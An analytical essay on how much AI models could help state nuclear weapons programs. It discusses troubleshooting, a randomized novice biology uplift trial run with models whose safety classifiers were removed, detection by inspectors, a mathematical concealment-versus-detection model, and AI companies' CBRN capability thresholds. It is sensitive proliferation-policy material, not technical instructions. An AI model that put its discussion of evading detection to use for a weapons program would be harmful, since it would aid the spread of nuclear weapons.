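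A model can look at a photograph of a bad weld and suggest what the welder did wrong, but the welder still has to practice. Automated machine tools, 3D printers and robots could eventually take over some of this work. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's survey expected modest gains for non-nuclear parts and manufacturing efficiency, but were skeptical about the most specialized and sensitive parts. Automation also requires new skills, since somebody has to learn to set up the machines and notice when they make errors.

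Manual skill is less of an obstacle for most states than for an amateur. A country that makes cars or aircraft already has machinists and welders, and its government can pay them to practice for a year. People who have handled plutonium are much harder to find. A model could teach the hired workers the procedures and warn them of common mistakes, but they would still need time in a properly equipped laboratory.

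### What the organization knows

When the American factory asked the designers about nicked and scratched parts, it was relying on knowledge that no single person had. A model with access to the drawings and past correspondence could answer some of these questions, or at least find the last time somebody asked. It could also detect when two workshops were using different versions of a drawing, and keep the sort of records that Fogbank's makers did not. Ordinary engineering software already does some of this, so a model would improve an existing tool.

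An AI system's usefulness would depend on what information people gave it. A leader like Iraq's Jafar, who kept his sections apart, would presumably not give all their files to one system. Keeping files separate can also be a sensible way to protect secrets, since a spy with access to such a system could copy the whole program's files.

A model can't make frightened people tell the truth. Staff who give their boss false production figures will probably enter the same figures into the computer. Bajema and Zarka mention the more ordinary problem that specialists in AI and in nuclear engineering seldom work in the same teams or even the same institutions. A government that functions well could fix this fairly easily, but the governments that most need help with organization are the least likely to do so.

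### How much time this could save

A hypothetical ten-year program might spend six years on construction and producing material and four on solving problems. If an AI model halved the time spent on problems, the program would save two years, or 20 percent. Even a model that solved every problem instantly would save only four years, because pouring concrete, making machines and enriching uranium take time regardless of how much the engineers know.

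The saving could be smaller if problem-solving overlaps with construction, since weapon designers can do a good deal while they wait for material. If two of the four years of problem-solving run alongside construction, the program takes eight years before any saving, and halving the time spent on problems shortens it by only one year.

The saving could also be larger, because programs sometimes build the wrong thing. Montgomery reports that Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's. He cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting machine took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for the simpler machines that countries developed themselves. If the program in the example loses a third of its six years to mistakes like this, and good advice prevents half of that loss, it saves one more year.

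Several programs ended because they were bombed or pressed to stop before the engineers had finished. Saving two or three years therefore improves a program's chance of success, even if its engineers would eventually have solved every problem on their own. If war, sabotage or a change of policy has a 10 percent chance of ending a program each year, the program has a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 43 percent chance of lasting eight.

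Allison and Herzog expect much more from AI than Montgomery does, but they accept that even "superintelligent design aids" would not get around the physical limits on material and throughput. In their mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection, these constraints limit how much technology can help a secret program.

### A trial with novices

Much of the testing of AI models on nuclear subjects is secret. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested whether the company's Claude model would share sensitive nuclear information, but the company did not disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic says nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company can hardly evaluate these risks alone, and it has since worked with the agency on a classifier to monitor for them.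 Even if the findings were public, they might not settle much about state programs, because testing whether a model gives away dangerous information is different from testing whether it makes a team of engineers faster.

More evidence is public in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial by researchers at Active Site, a group in Massachusetts, that tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers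 that normally block dangerous requests.

Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They had a well-equipped laboratory, a short statement of each goal, and an inventory of materials that included some they did not need. All of them received four hours of training in using AI models before they knew which group they would be in.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
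| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no measurable difference to the main result. In cell culture, the difference between the groups just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

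A member of the trial's team wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that the main result surprised most specialists and forecasters. Many people had expected OpenAI's o3 to be more helpful to beginners because it had already beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

The detailed results don't really support the conclusion that AI cannot teach people to work with their hands. Keeping cells alive takes careful handling over many days, and the group with models did better at it. That group struggled more with molecular cloning, for which the models had to analyze DNA sequences and recommend materials, and often did so incorrectly. People with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Bad answers were therefore at least part of the problem, and today's models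 should give fewer of them because they are considerably better than those of mid-2025.

Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because beginners want to see the hand movements. About 40 percent of the participants with access to AI models never uploaded a picture, so they got no feedback on what was in front of them.

The trial was also too small to support firm conclusions about the main result. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

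Models seem to help novices far more with tasks that can be done entirely at a computer than with tasks that also require physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices on written questions, coding and similar biology tasks. If this carries over to nuclear work, a program's designers and analysts would benefit sooner than its workshop staff.

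States employ experts, though, and it isn't obvious which way that changes the result. Experts have less to learn from a model, but they ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. They also work on a problem for years, in teams, with colleagues who can do the hands-on work. The post for METR argues that researchers should start trying out studies of expert teams now, even though these would probably be much harder to run than this trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the work is new.

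Some of these difficulties would be smaller in a study of industrial troubleshooting. Researchers could give experienced engineers an unfamiliar but harmless industrial process and measure how long they took to get it running reliably, with and without an AI model. This would test whether AI can shorten the slow troubleshooting that held up many enrichment programs, though not whether it can help with weapon design.

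### Can a program absorb the help?

Montgomery thinks people overrate new technologies because they look only at who can get them. Users also have to put a technology to work and adapt their existing systems to it, and other governments may react in ways that cancel out the gain. By his account, there were at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. The states that seek outside help are often the ones least able to use it. He expects AI, 3D printing and better remote sensing to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons.

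Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already widely used. A state is likely to have many people who use it at work long before a weapons program needs them, much as Ukraine had drone racers who became the core of its military drone operations. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models good at mathematics, coding and science, so nobody has to build a special nuclear model. Allison and Herzog cite several earlier works for the idea that AI could replace scarce experts, including a 2025 chapter on AI and nuclear weapons by Kaplow and Musto.

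This is a good answer to the argument that states will struggle to adopt AI. One of the main defects of Khan's drawings was that they assumed an industry his customers did not have. A model does not have this defect, because an engineer can tell it which machines and materials are available and ask for a plan that suits them. He can also ask it questions when the plan fails.

This answer is weaker against Montgomery's point about changing existing systems. A program that has spent years on one method of enrichment can't easily switch to another, even if a model correctly advises it to. Rival departments may ignore advice that favors the other side, as Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programs might have done, and a ruler in a hurry may still insist on the more impressive machine. The drone racers are a favorable comparison because Ukraine was fighting for its survival and had every reason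 not to obstruct them.

Bajema and Zarka also suggest that programs may not want AI, because states solved most of these problems long ago with traditional methods, which programs may prefer to copy. This seems right for expensive custom systems but is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which costs little to try and can help people copy an old method as well as invent a new one.

### Who gains most

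The states that already have nuclear weapons have the best data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes a February 2026 roundtable in Washington where more than sixty specialists discussed AI. They thought AI might automate parts of nuclear weapons research where a lot of data has accumulated, such as simulations of explosions and studies of how weapons age. This fits the argument about data, but it is a judgment about where AI could be useful, not a measurement of what weapons laboratories have gained from it. These states don't need help to get a first bomb, but AI might let them maintain their weapons more cheaply, and Allison and Herzog mention the possibility of entirely new kinds of warhead.

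Weak programs are the least able to use AI's help, although they need it most. Experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. Better instructions would have done little to help Libya, which left equipment in unopened crates.

Latent states such as Japan, by contrast, have excellent engineers and institutions that work, and mostly lack experience of weaponization. A model could fill part of that gap, and they would know how to use the help. But they could probably build a weapon fairly quickly without AI, and they have not wanted one enough to try. Montgomery lists Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored the idea and went no further, apparently for lack of a clear motive.

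Bajema and Zarka's main finding is that capable states gain most from AI, but in their appendix they suggest that it may matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, whose designs are already highly developed. Both can be true if the state that gains most is a technically competent newcomer.

AI would probably increase the chance of a new nuclear arsenal most in a state that wants the weapon, has capable engineers and lets them work, but has few people who have done the job before. Iran may now be close to being such a state, since the replacements for its dead specialists have to learn from the remaining colleagues and records. A model that could explain old test reports and suggest what to try next would help them much more than it would have helped Libya's engineers or would help Los Alamos today.

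## Whether AI would change detection and the decision to build

A state with capable engineers and a good AI model may still decide against nuclear weapons. Its leaders may expect other governments to discover a program and stop it, or they may see no need for the weapons. AI would do much more to spread nuclear weapons if it also weakened these restraints.

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, counts at least 29 states that took steps toward nuclear weapons. Nineteen of them tried to build the weapons and ten succeeded, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Narang counts nineteen attempts and Hymans counts seventeen because they use different criteria for what qualifies as an attempt.

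### Hedging, sprinting and hiding

Most research is about why states want nuclear weapons. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, studied how they pursue them and described four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* explains a state's choice among these strategies as a series of yes-or-no questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in the review *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*.

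A state that hedges develops some of the technology but puts off the decision to build a weapon. Argentina and Brazil did this without facing a serious threat. Japan and Germany face threats but have an American promise of protection, so they keep the option in case the promise fails. Sweden and Switzerland had no such promise, but their politicians never agreed on building a bomb.

If a threatened state's politicians do agree, its next concern is whether anyone can stop it. A state that is too large or advanced to stop can sprint, building the weapon as fast as it can without much concern for secrecy. Narang puts the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India in this group. A weaker state may find a great power willing to shelter its program for reasons of its own. The United States tolerated Pakistan's program after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it wanted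 Pakistan's help, and Israel and North Korea also had shelter. A state that can neither sprint nor find shelter has to hide its program.

Of the ten states that succeeded, six sprinted, three had shelter, and only South Africa hid its program. Libya, Iraq and Syria also tried to hide theirs, but other governments caught them. Even South Africa's secrecy was incomplete, since the superpowers spotted its test site in 1977.

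Narang expects more states to hide their nuclear weapons programs in future, because most of those that might still seek the weapons are weak enough for others to stop. Participants in a discussion of his work thought hiding was the most disruptive strategy, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). The discovery of a hidden program can lead to war, and failure to discover it gives other states no warning of a new nuclear arsenal.

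AI would mainly save time for a sprinter or a sheltered state, because other governments probably know about the program already. A hedger could use AI to shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. That might let it put off the decision for longer, but its neighbors would have less warning if it went ahead. A hider would gain the most from AI that made its program less visible, and how much AI could hide depends on what other governments monitor.

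### Why inspectors watch the material

Inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them is much easier to detect than weaponization, and their legal powers also center on nuclear material.

The IAEA considers weaponization when it works out the routes a particular state might take to a bomb. But some member states question its right to investigate suspected weapons work that involves no nuclear material. They often cite a 2005 statement by Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, that its authority was limited without "some nexus linking the activity to nuclear material". VCDNP's *IAEA Safeguards Staying Ahead of the Game* (2019), a study from a Vienna think tank, argues that these states have misread him. The inspection agreements contain no such condition, and he meant that a politically divided board is easier to persuade when nuclear material is involved.

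Even if VCDNP is right about the law, the IAEA rarely uses its strongest power, the special inspection. By 2019 it had formally demanded one at an undeclared location only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

AI would most plausibly help a state program by providing know-how, much of it for weaponization, where inspectors see little anyway. If AI let a state design a weapon with twenty people instead of forty, the IAEA's chance of detecting the work would fall very little, because it was already poor with forty. Intelligence services would lose more, because they would have fewer people to recruit or eavesdrop on.

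The state would still have to build an enrichment plant or take material from one that inspectors visit. AI might help there too. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2025) reports that experts at a January 2025 IAEA workshop accepted that AI may have uses in enrichment and reprocessing. If AI helped the state make more of its own parts, the state would also buy less abroad, and foreign purchases have exposed programs before. But the plant would still need a building, power and uranium.

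A state like Iran, which probably still has its enriched uranium, is the worrying exception. Most of its remaining work is weaponization, the part outsiders are least able to detect.

### A model of the race

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of the contest between states that hide nuclear programs (proliferators) and the inspectors and intelligence services that look for them (detectors). They score each side's capability in arbitrary units. Proliferators start at 20 and detectors at 50. The Relative Advantage Index is the proliferators' score minus the detectors' score, so it starts at −30. The starting values reflect a widely held view that detectors are well ahead today.

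The proliferators' score, P, follows a logistic curve, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. In the slowest of three scenarios, after t years it is

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t))

The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, such as how much material a plant can process. Without it, the score would double every three years, roughly the pace at which 3D printing and similar technologies have spread. The detectors' score rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and then to 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose steps because detection has tended to improve after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

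The chance of detecting a program depends on the index:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The chance of detection is 89 percent when detectors lead by 5 points, 55 percent when the two sides are level, and 21 percent when proliferators lead by 5. It never falls below 10 percent, because even the best-hidden program may have a defector. Most of the change therefore happens while the scores are close.

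The last input to the model is the rate at which states try to build weapons in secret. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten latent states has a 0.5 percent chance of trying in any year, which gives 0.05 attempts a year, or one every twenty years. As a check, they count four secret programs discovered between 1991 and 2024. Two of these had begun before 1991, and the other two give a rate of about 0.06 a year over the 34 years.

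The proliferators catch up when P reaches 55, which happens at t = 6.3 years. To get the expected number of undetected attempts, the model multiplies the attempt rate at each moment by the chance that detectors miss the program, and adds this up over ten years. A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer, because detectors find almost everything before the crossover and soon miss about 90 percent after it. Multiplying the 3.7 years left after the crossover by 0.05 attempts per year and by 0.9 gives about 0.17, which matches the published figure. This corresponds to a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

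The other scenarios have faster AI, heavy investment in detection, or both. The heavy investment, which Allison and Herzog call a "moonshot", adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores. The crossover dates in the table follow from their equations.

| Doubling time of proliferators' capability | Crossover | Undetected attempts in ten years | Crossover with heavy investment | Undetected attempts with heavy investment |
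|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 10.3 years | About 0 |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

With the fastest AI, heavy investment is nearly useless because it delays the crossover by only four months. With the slowest AI, it delays the crossover by four years. Allison and Herzog treat the crossover in that case as never coming, but the detectors' score stops at 82 while the proliferators' score is heading for 120, so the crossover comes shortly after the ten-year period ends. Over fifteen years, with no further improvements in detection, the expected number of undetected attempts would be about 0.2. The four-year delay is certainly worthwhile, but it achieves less than the near-zero figure in the table suggests.

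All these results assume that states try equally often regardless of their chances of success. In another version, the attempt rate rises to as much as four times its original level as the proliferators pull far ahead. The expected number of undetected attempts within ten years stays at 0.17 in the slowest scenario, but rises from 0.26 to 0.36 in the middle one and from 0.40 to 1.44 in the fastest. An expected number of 1.44 means a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. Heavy investment in detection reduces that number only to 0.90.

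### What the numbers depend on

The article gives the detection formula twice, with opposite signs. Equation 2 makes detection more likely as proliferators pull ahead, which is clearly an error. Equation 5, used above, has the right sign and produces the published results.

In this model, AI alone cannot produce a large result. A rate of 0.05 attempts a year gives 0.5 attempts in ten years, and at most 90 percent of attempts escape detection, so the result cannot exceed 0.45. The fastest scenario already reaches 0.40, so even if AI doubled proliferators' capability every week, the result would rise from there by no more than 0.05.

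The jump from 0.40 to 1.44 therefore comes from the assumption that attempts become up to four times as frequent. Allison and Herzog picked that number to represent two or three more states deciding to try, and they say openly that it rests on plausibility rather than precedent. If attempts only doubled, the result would be about 0.7. (The slope printed in the article actually gives about 0.42 and 1.34 for the two faster scenarios. A slope twice as steep gives nearly the published figures.)

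The basic attempt rate is also less certain than it appears. It counts only discovered programs, but the model is meant to estimate undetected ones.

Some of the other problems matter less. Allison and Herzog say they calibrated the model to the IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion, but their formula gives almost 100 percent when detectors are 30 points ahead. A flatter curve that starts at 90 percent raises the baseline result only from 0.17 to about 0.18, although heavy investment then reduces it to about 0.05 instead of nearly zero. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but in their equation it would reduce the risk by about 6 percent.

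The model's assumption most open to challenge is that better AI makes weapons programs harder to detect. The growth rate in its fastest scenario comes from an estimate that some AI capabilities double every seven months. The model treats each doubling as a doubling in a state's ability to escape detection, but AI that writes better software does not necessarily make an enrichment plant harder to find. The model also assumes that weapons programs adopt each advance immediately. Perry World House argues that armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it, and secret weapons programs are unlikely to be faster.

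A program may succeed even if it is detected. Other governments knew a good deal about North Korea's program, and North Korea still built the bomb. An undetected program may also fail, but the model counts every attempt that escapes detection, whether or not it ends in a weapon. It is therefore of little use for estimating the main benefit a program might get from AI, which is being able to finish.

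Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic for organizing the problem. *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog 2025), a web page where readers can change the inputs, describes the model as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". The model can't be used to predict whether a crossover is coming, but it makes a good case for improving detection early, because an upgrade that arrives after the crossover may be too small to reverse it.

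### What AI does for the inspectors

In the model, proliferators get the full benefit of AI's growth, while detectors improve only in occasional steps. This is partly justified because, as Allison and Herzog note, useful software can sit idle for years while officials validate it and governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets. The IAEA planned to use the ideas from its 2025 workshop in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, which guides fundraising for work outside its regular budget.

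Still, inspectors already use AI. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool for reviewing surveillance video from nuclear sites in the European Union. It cut the number of events that inspectors had to examine from 700 in six months to 11. But IAEA cameras are only at sites that governments have declared, so the tool would have no video from a secret enrichment plant.

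Satellite images could do more to find secret plants. The IAEA acquired just over 2,800 commercial images in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about eight a day for the whole world, while commercial satellites now photograph much of the Earth daily at high resolution. Software could examine all of those pictures, which are too many for people to look at.

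Secret plants are so rare that even good software would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a program examines 100,000 industrial sites, one of which is a secret plant. If it flags 99 percent of secret plants and 1 percent of other sites, it will probably catch the plant but also flag about 1,000 factories and warehouses. Analysts would have to check each flagged site against other evidence, such as trade records or heat images. The software also has few real examples to learn from, and states disguise their plants. Allison and Herzog accept that fully automatic detection remains difficult.

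Nuclear tests are easier for software to recognize. The test-ban organization uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes in its monitoring data. It has thousands of earthquakes to train on, though far fewer nuclear tests. Testing therefore remains likely to expose a hidden program, which limits what the program can do to prove that a compact weapon works.

In Iran, the main problem is that inspectors lack access, which better software would not restore. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA (2026) had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Satellites can still photograph the sites, but they cannot measure the uranium there. The agency's workshop also judged that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend what the agency should conclude about a country.

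Specialists disagree about whether secret nuclear programs will remain detectable. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts and list confidence in finding such programs among the old assumptions that new technology is undermining. However, they are describing a range of expert opinion, and they also expect the same technologies to create opportunities for arms control.

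AI probably helps detectors search for nuclear material more than the model allows for, and helps hiders more in weaponization. Since a program needs both material and weaponization, detection should remain fairly strong against states that still have to make their material, but it would be much weaker against a state that already has material outside inspection.

### Who wants the bomb

The historical record suggests that politics matters more than difficulty or fear of discovery in whether states build nuclear weapons. An essay from the Cato Institute points out that Canada could easily have had them by the 1960s but declined to make the effort. Italy and Norway hardly considered it. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs and then stopped, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons that were already on their territory. Pressure from the nuclear powers explains some of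 this restraint, but a technology that makes the bomb easier to build changes little for a government that doesn't want one.

Some governments have also used their ability to make a bomb to deter attacks or gain influence without building one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among them. AI might make the threat to build a bomb more believable by shortening the work that remains. Some governments might then be content not to build one, but a rival might also be persuaded to strike first.

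The ten latent states in Allison and Herzog's model show how much demand can matter. Each has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to build a weapon in a given year, for a total of 5 percent. If one of them lost faith in its ally and its own chance rose to 15.5 percent, the total would be 20 percent. The model attributes the same fourfold increase to a large technological advantage, but this one would happen without any AI. If that state's decision frightened a neighbor into following, the total would rise further. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that their model leaves out such alliances and rivalries.

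Japan is the obvious country to watch. In late September 2026 its defense minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, again urged the government to debate acquiring nuclear weapons "without taboos and without excluding options", according to the Carnegie Endowment's newsletter. He was responding to the growing nuclear threat from China. This may not mean that Japan is about to build a bomb. As Shaw explains, Narang found that Japanese leaders have hinted at nuclear weapons whenever their security worsened, and that the United States has responded each time by repeating its promise to protect Japan. The hints have worked because Washington wanted to keep that promise. If a Japanese government doubted that it still did, it could draw on excellent engineers and a large stock of plutonium, and it would have little need to hide the program if the United States chose to tolerate it.

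Other developments in 2026 point toward more interest in nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February, and in May a conference of NPT members ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House. By the start of October, Russia had warned NATO that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if the alliance tried to isolate Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Other governments may conclude from the war with Iran that having most of what a bomb requires is more dangerous than having nothing or a finished weapon, since nobody has bombed North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

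In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" meant to protect other European states. If those states believe him, they have less reason to build their own nuclear weapons, even if they stop trusting the United States.

AI could increase demand for nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits how far technologically powerful states can impose their wishes on weaker ones. If AI gives a few countries a large military and economic lead, countries that fall behind may see a nuclear weapon as the one defense that still works. They would have this motive even if AI models gave no technical help with nuclear weapons.

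## How AI companies and laws define dangerous nuclear capability

AI companies publish rules that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, usually before their models have them. When a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, which is called designation, it has to strengthen the model's safeguards, such as refusals, filters, account checks and protection against theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its rules, explains the original idea that a company should feel some urgency to develop certain protections once it has publicly called a capability unsafe without them.

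Thresholds also differ by who would receive the help. A novice threshold applies when a model significantly helps people with basic technical training, and a state-program threshold applies when it significantly helps a government program that already has experts. Most companies have grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN and used the same thresholds for all four.

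One way to compare the rules is to check whether they cover a hypothetical AI model that can't help a beginner but helps experienced engineers find faults, and cuts two years off a state's ten-year weapons program. If the argument for worrying about states is right, a good rule should count this model as dangerous.

### Anthropic's threshold for state programs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two CBRN thresholds. A model reached one of them, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, while defenses might not improve to match.

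That reasoning suits biology better than nuclear weapons. Taken literally, it means a model could hardly ever reach CBRN-3 through nuclear knowledge alone, because knowledge doesn't provide fissile material. Anthropic may have meant something looser. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the company said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of worrying CBRN capabilities but shared it only with selected organizations, so the public can't tell how much nuclear knowledge would have been enough.

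In March 2025 Anthropic added CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams, for example by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. The troubleshooting model would probably have qualified, though it is debatable whether saving 20 percent of the time is substantial. The examples did not include concealment, so a model that mainly helped a program stay hidden might not have qualified.

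Limiting the threshold to moderately resourced programs was sensible, because competent newcomers probably have the most to gain from AI.

CBRN-4 was weak on what would happen once a model reached it. Anthropic expected to need a higher level of safeguards, called ASL-4. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, points out that the company never clearly defined that level. The existing level, ASL-3, was meant to protect against non-state attackers. Anthropic introduced it in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, having judged that its earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below CBRN-3 not to need it.

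### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy's weapons thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. One threshold still concerns novices. The other no longer mentions state programs and refers instead to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, describes that second kind of help more precisely. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars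 and recent PhDs from top programs.

Apart from the small budget, this test would describe well the help a latent state might want from AI for weaponization, since such a state may have no experienced weapon designers. But Anthropic applies the test only to chemical and biological weapons, and only to those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A terrorist group's single crude nuclear bomb would kill far fewer people than the pandemic did, but a war between two nuclear-armed states might kill a comparable number. Even this very high bar therefore gives some reason to include help to states.

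The policy does not explain why it no longer covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic mainly justifies the rewrite by arguing that the overall danger depends on all AI developers, and that the world might be less safe if a careful company stopped while others continued. This explains why Anthropic now makes fewer unconditional promises, but not why it removed nuclear weapons and kept two other kinds of weapon.

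Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic may now think nuclear and radiological risks are unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published under the new policy in February, offers some support for this. Anthropic prefers to concentrate on a few risks, which it chooses by these criteria:

- The risk combines great potential damage with a high enough likelihood.
- AI clearly adds to the risk beyond what other technologies do.
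- The risk still looks serious in the light of history. Attacks that have been rare or not very damaging get lower priority, unless AI is likely to change the pattern.
- Other considerations include whether the threat is hard to notice early, and whether work on it would help with other threats.

A terrorist nuclear bomb meets these criteria poorly, because no group has ever exploded one and AI does little to ease the shortage of fissile material. A state program meets them better, since ten states have built nuclear weapons and a war could do enormous damage, but how much AI adds is uncertain. Early warning is reasonably good for enrichment and poor for weaponization. The report analyzes four threats, none of them nuclear, so one can only infer how Anthropic would apply its criteria to nuclear weapons.

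Another possible reason for the omission is that Anthropic depends on the US government to test its models for nuclear capability. A company that can neither measure the capability by itself nor publish the results might reasonably leave a threshold out of its public policy and handle the danger elsewhere. The omission would then not be a reason to think the danger is small.

Anthropic has not brought nuclear weapons back since. Its August 2026 risk report covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) gives essentially the same list.

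### What remains in the current policy

Version 3.4 could still cover nuclear weapons through its threshold for automated research. The threshold applies to AI systems that fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples of such fields include weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself.

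Anthropic recommends that at that point a developer should show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is broader than CBRN-4 in one way, because it covers the most powerful governments as well as moderately resourced ones. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow it alone.

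Among fields of research, Anthropic currently evaluates models only on AI research. It thinks models are likely to be strongest there, that progress is easier to assess than in other fields, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. It will consider the threshold reached when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

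The troubleshooting model saves an ordinary weapons program a fifth of its time, which is far short of the threshold's requirement that a model dramatically accelerate the best teams in the world. A model could therefore help a competent newcomer considerably, perhaps for years, before it reached the only part of the policy that mentions states. Removing nuclear weapons from the novice threshold made little difference, because nuclear advice could hardly have triggered it. The removal of CBRN-4 was more significant because that rule came closest to describing the more plausible danger, which is help to a state program.

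Anthropic still addresses nuclear weapons in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's AI law and other regulations. Anthropic says the framework covers nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical, biological and cyber ones, and includes tiers for evaluating models. In the same announcement, shortly before the California law took effect in January 2026, the company praised the law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon such commitments later. Less than two months later, it dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy without giving a reason, so the compliance framework has practical importance.

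### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used one risk scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model was a medium risk if it improved experts' ability to create a known threat, for example by supplying tacit knowledge. It was a high risk if it enabled people with basic training to create one, or helped an expert develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower.

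The troubleshooting model would have been rated a medium risk, so OpenAI could have released it. The company reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk because they already have expertise and a reputation to protect. That makes sense for a university biologist, who would ruin his career by making a weapon, but not for a government scientist hired to make one. OpenAI recognized that chemical and biological weapons have less demanding material requirements, but it still put nuclear weapons on the same scale.

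OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) introduced five criteria, partly influenced by a framework from Meta. OpenAI "tracks" a capability only if its risk meets all five. Tracking means testing new models for the capability and preparing safeguards for set thresholds. The last two columns of this table apply the criteria separately to a terrorist bomb and a state program, which OpenAI did not do.

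| Criterion | What it requires | Terrorist bomb | State program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | Weak, for lack of material | Yes, if the state can get material |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Partly | Partly, and they would need expert users |
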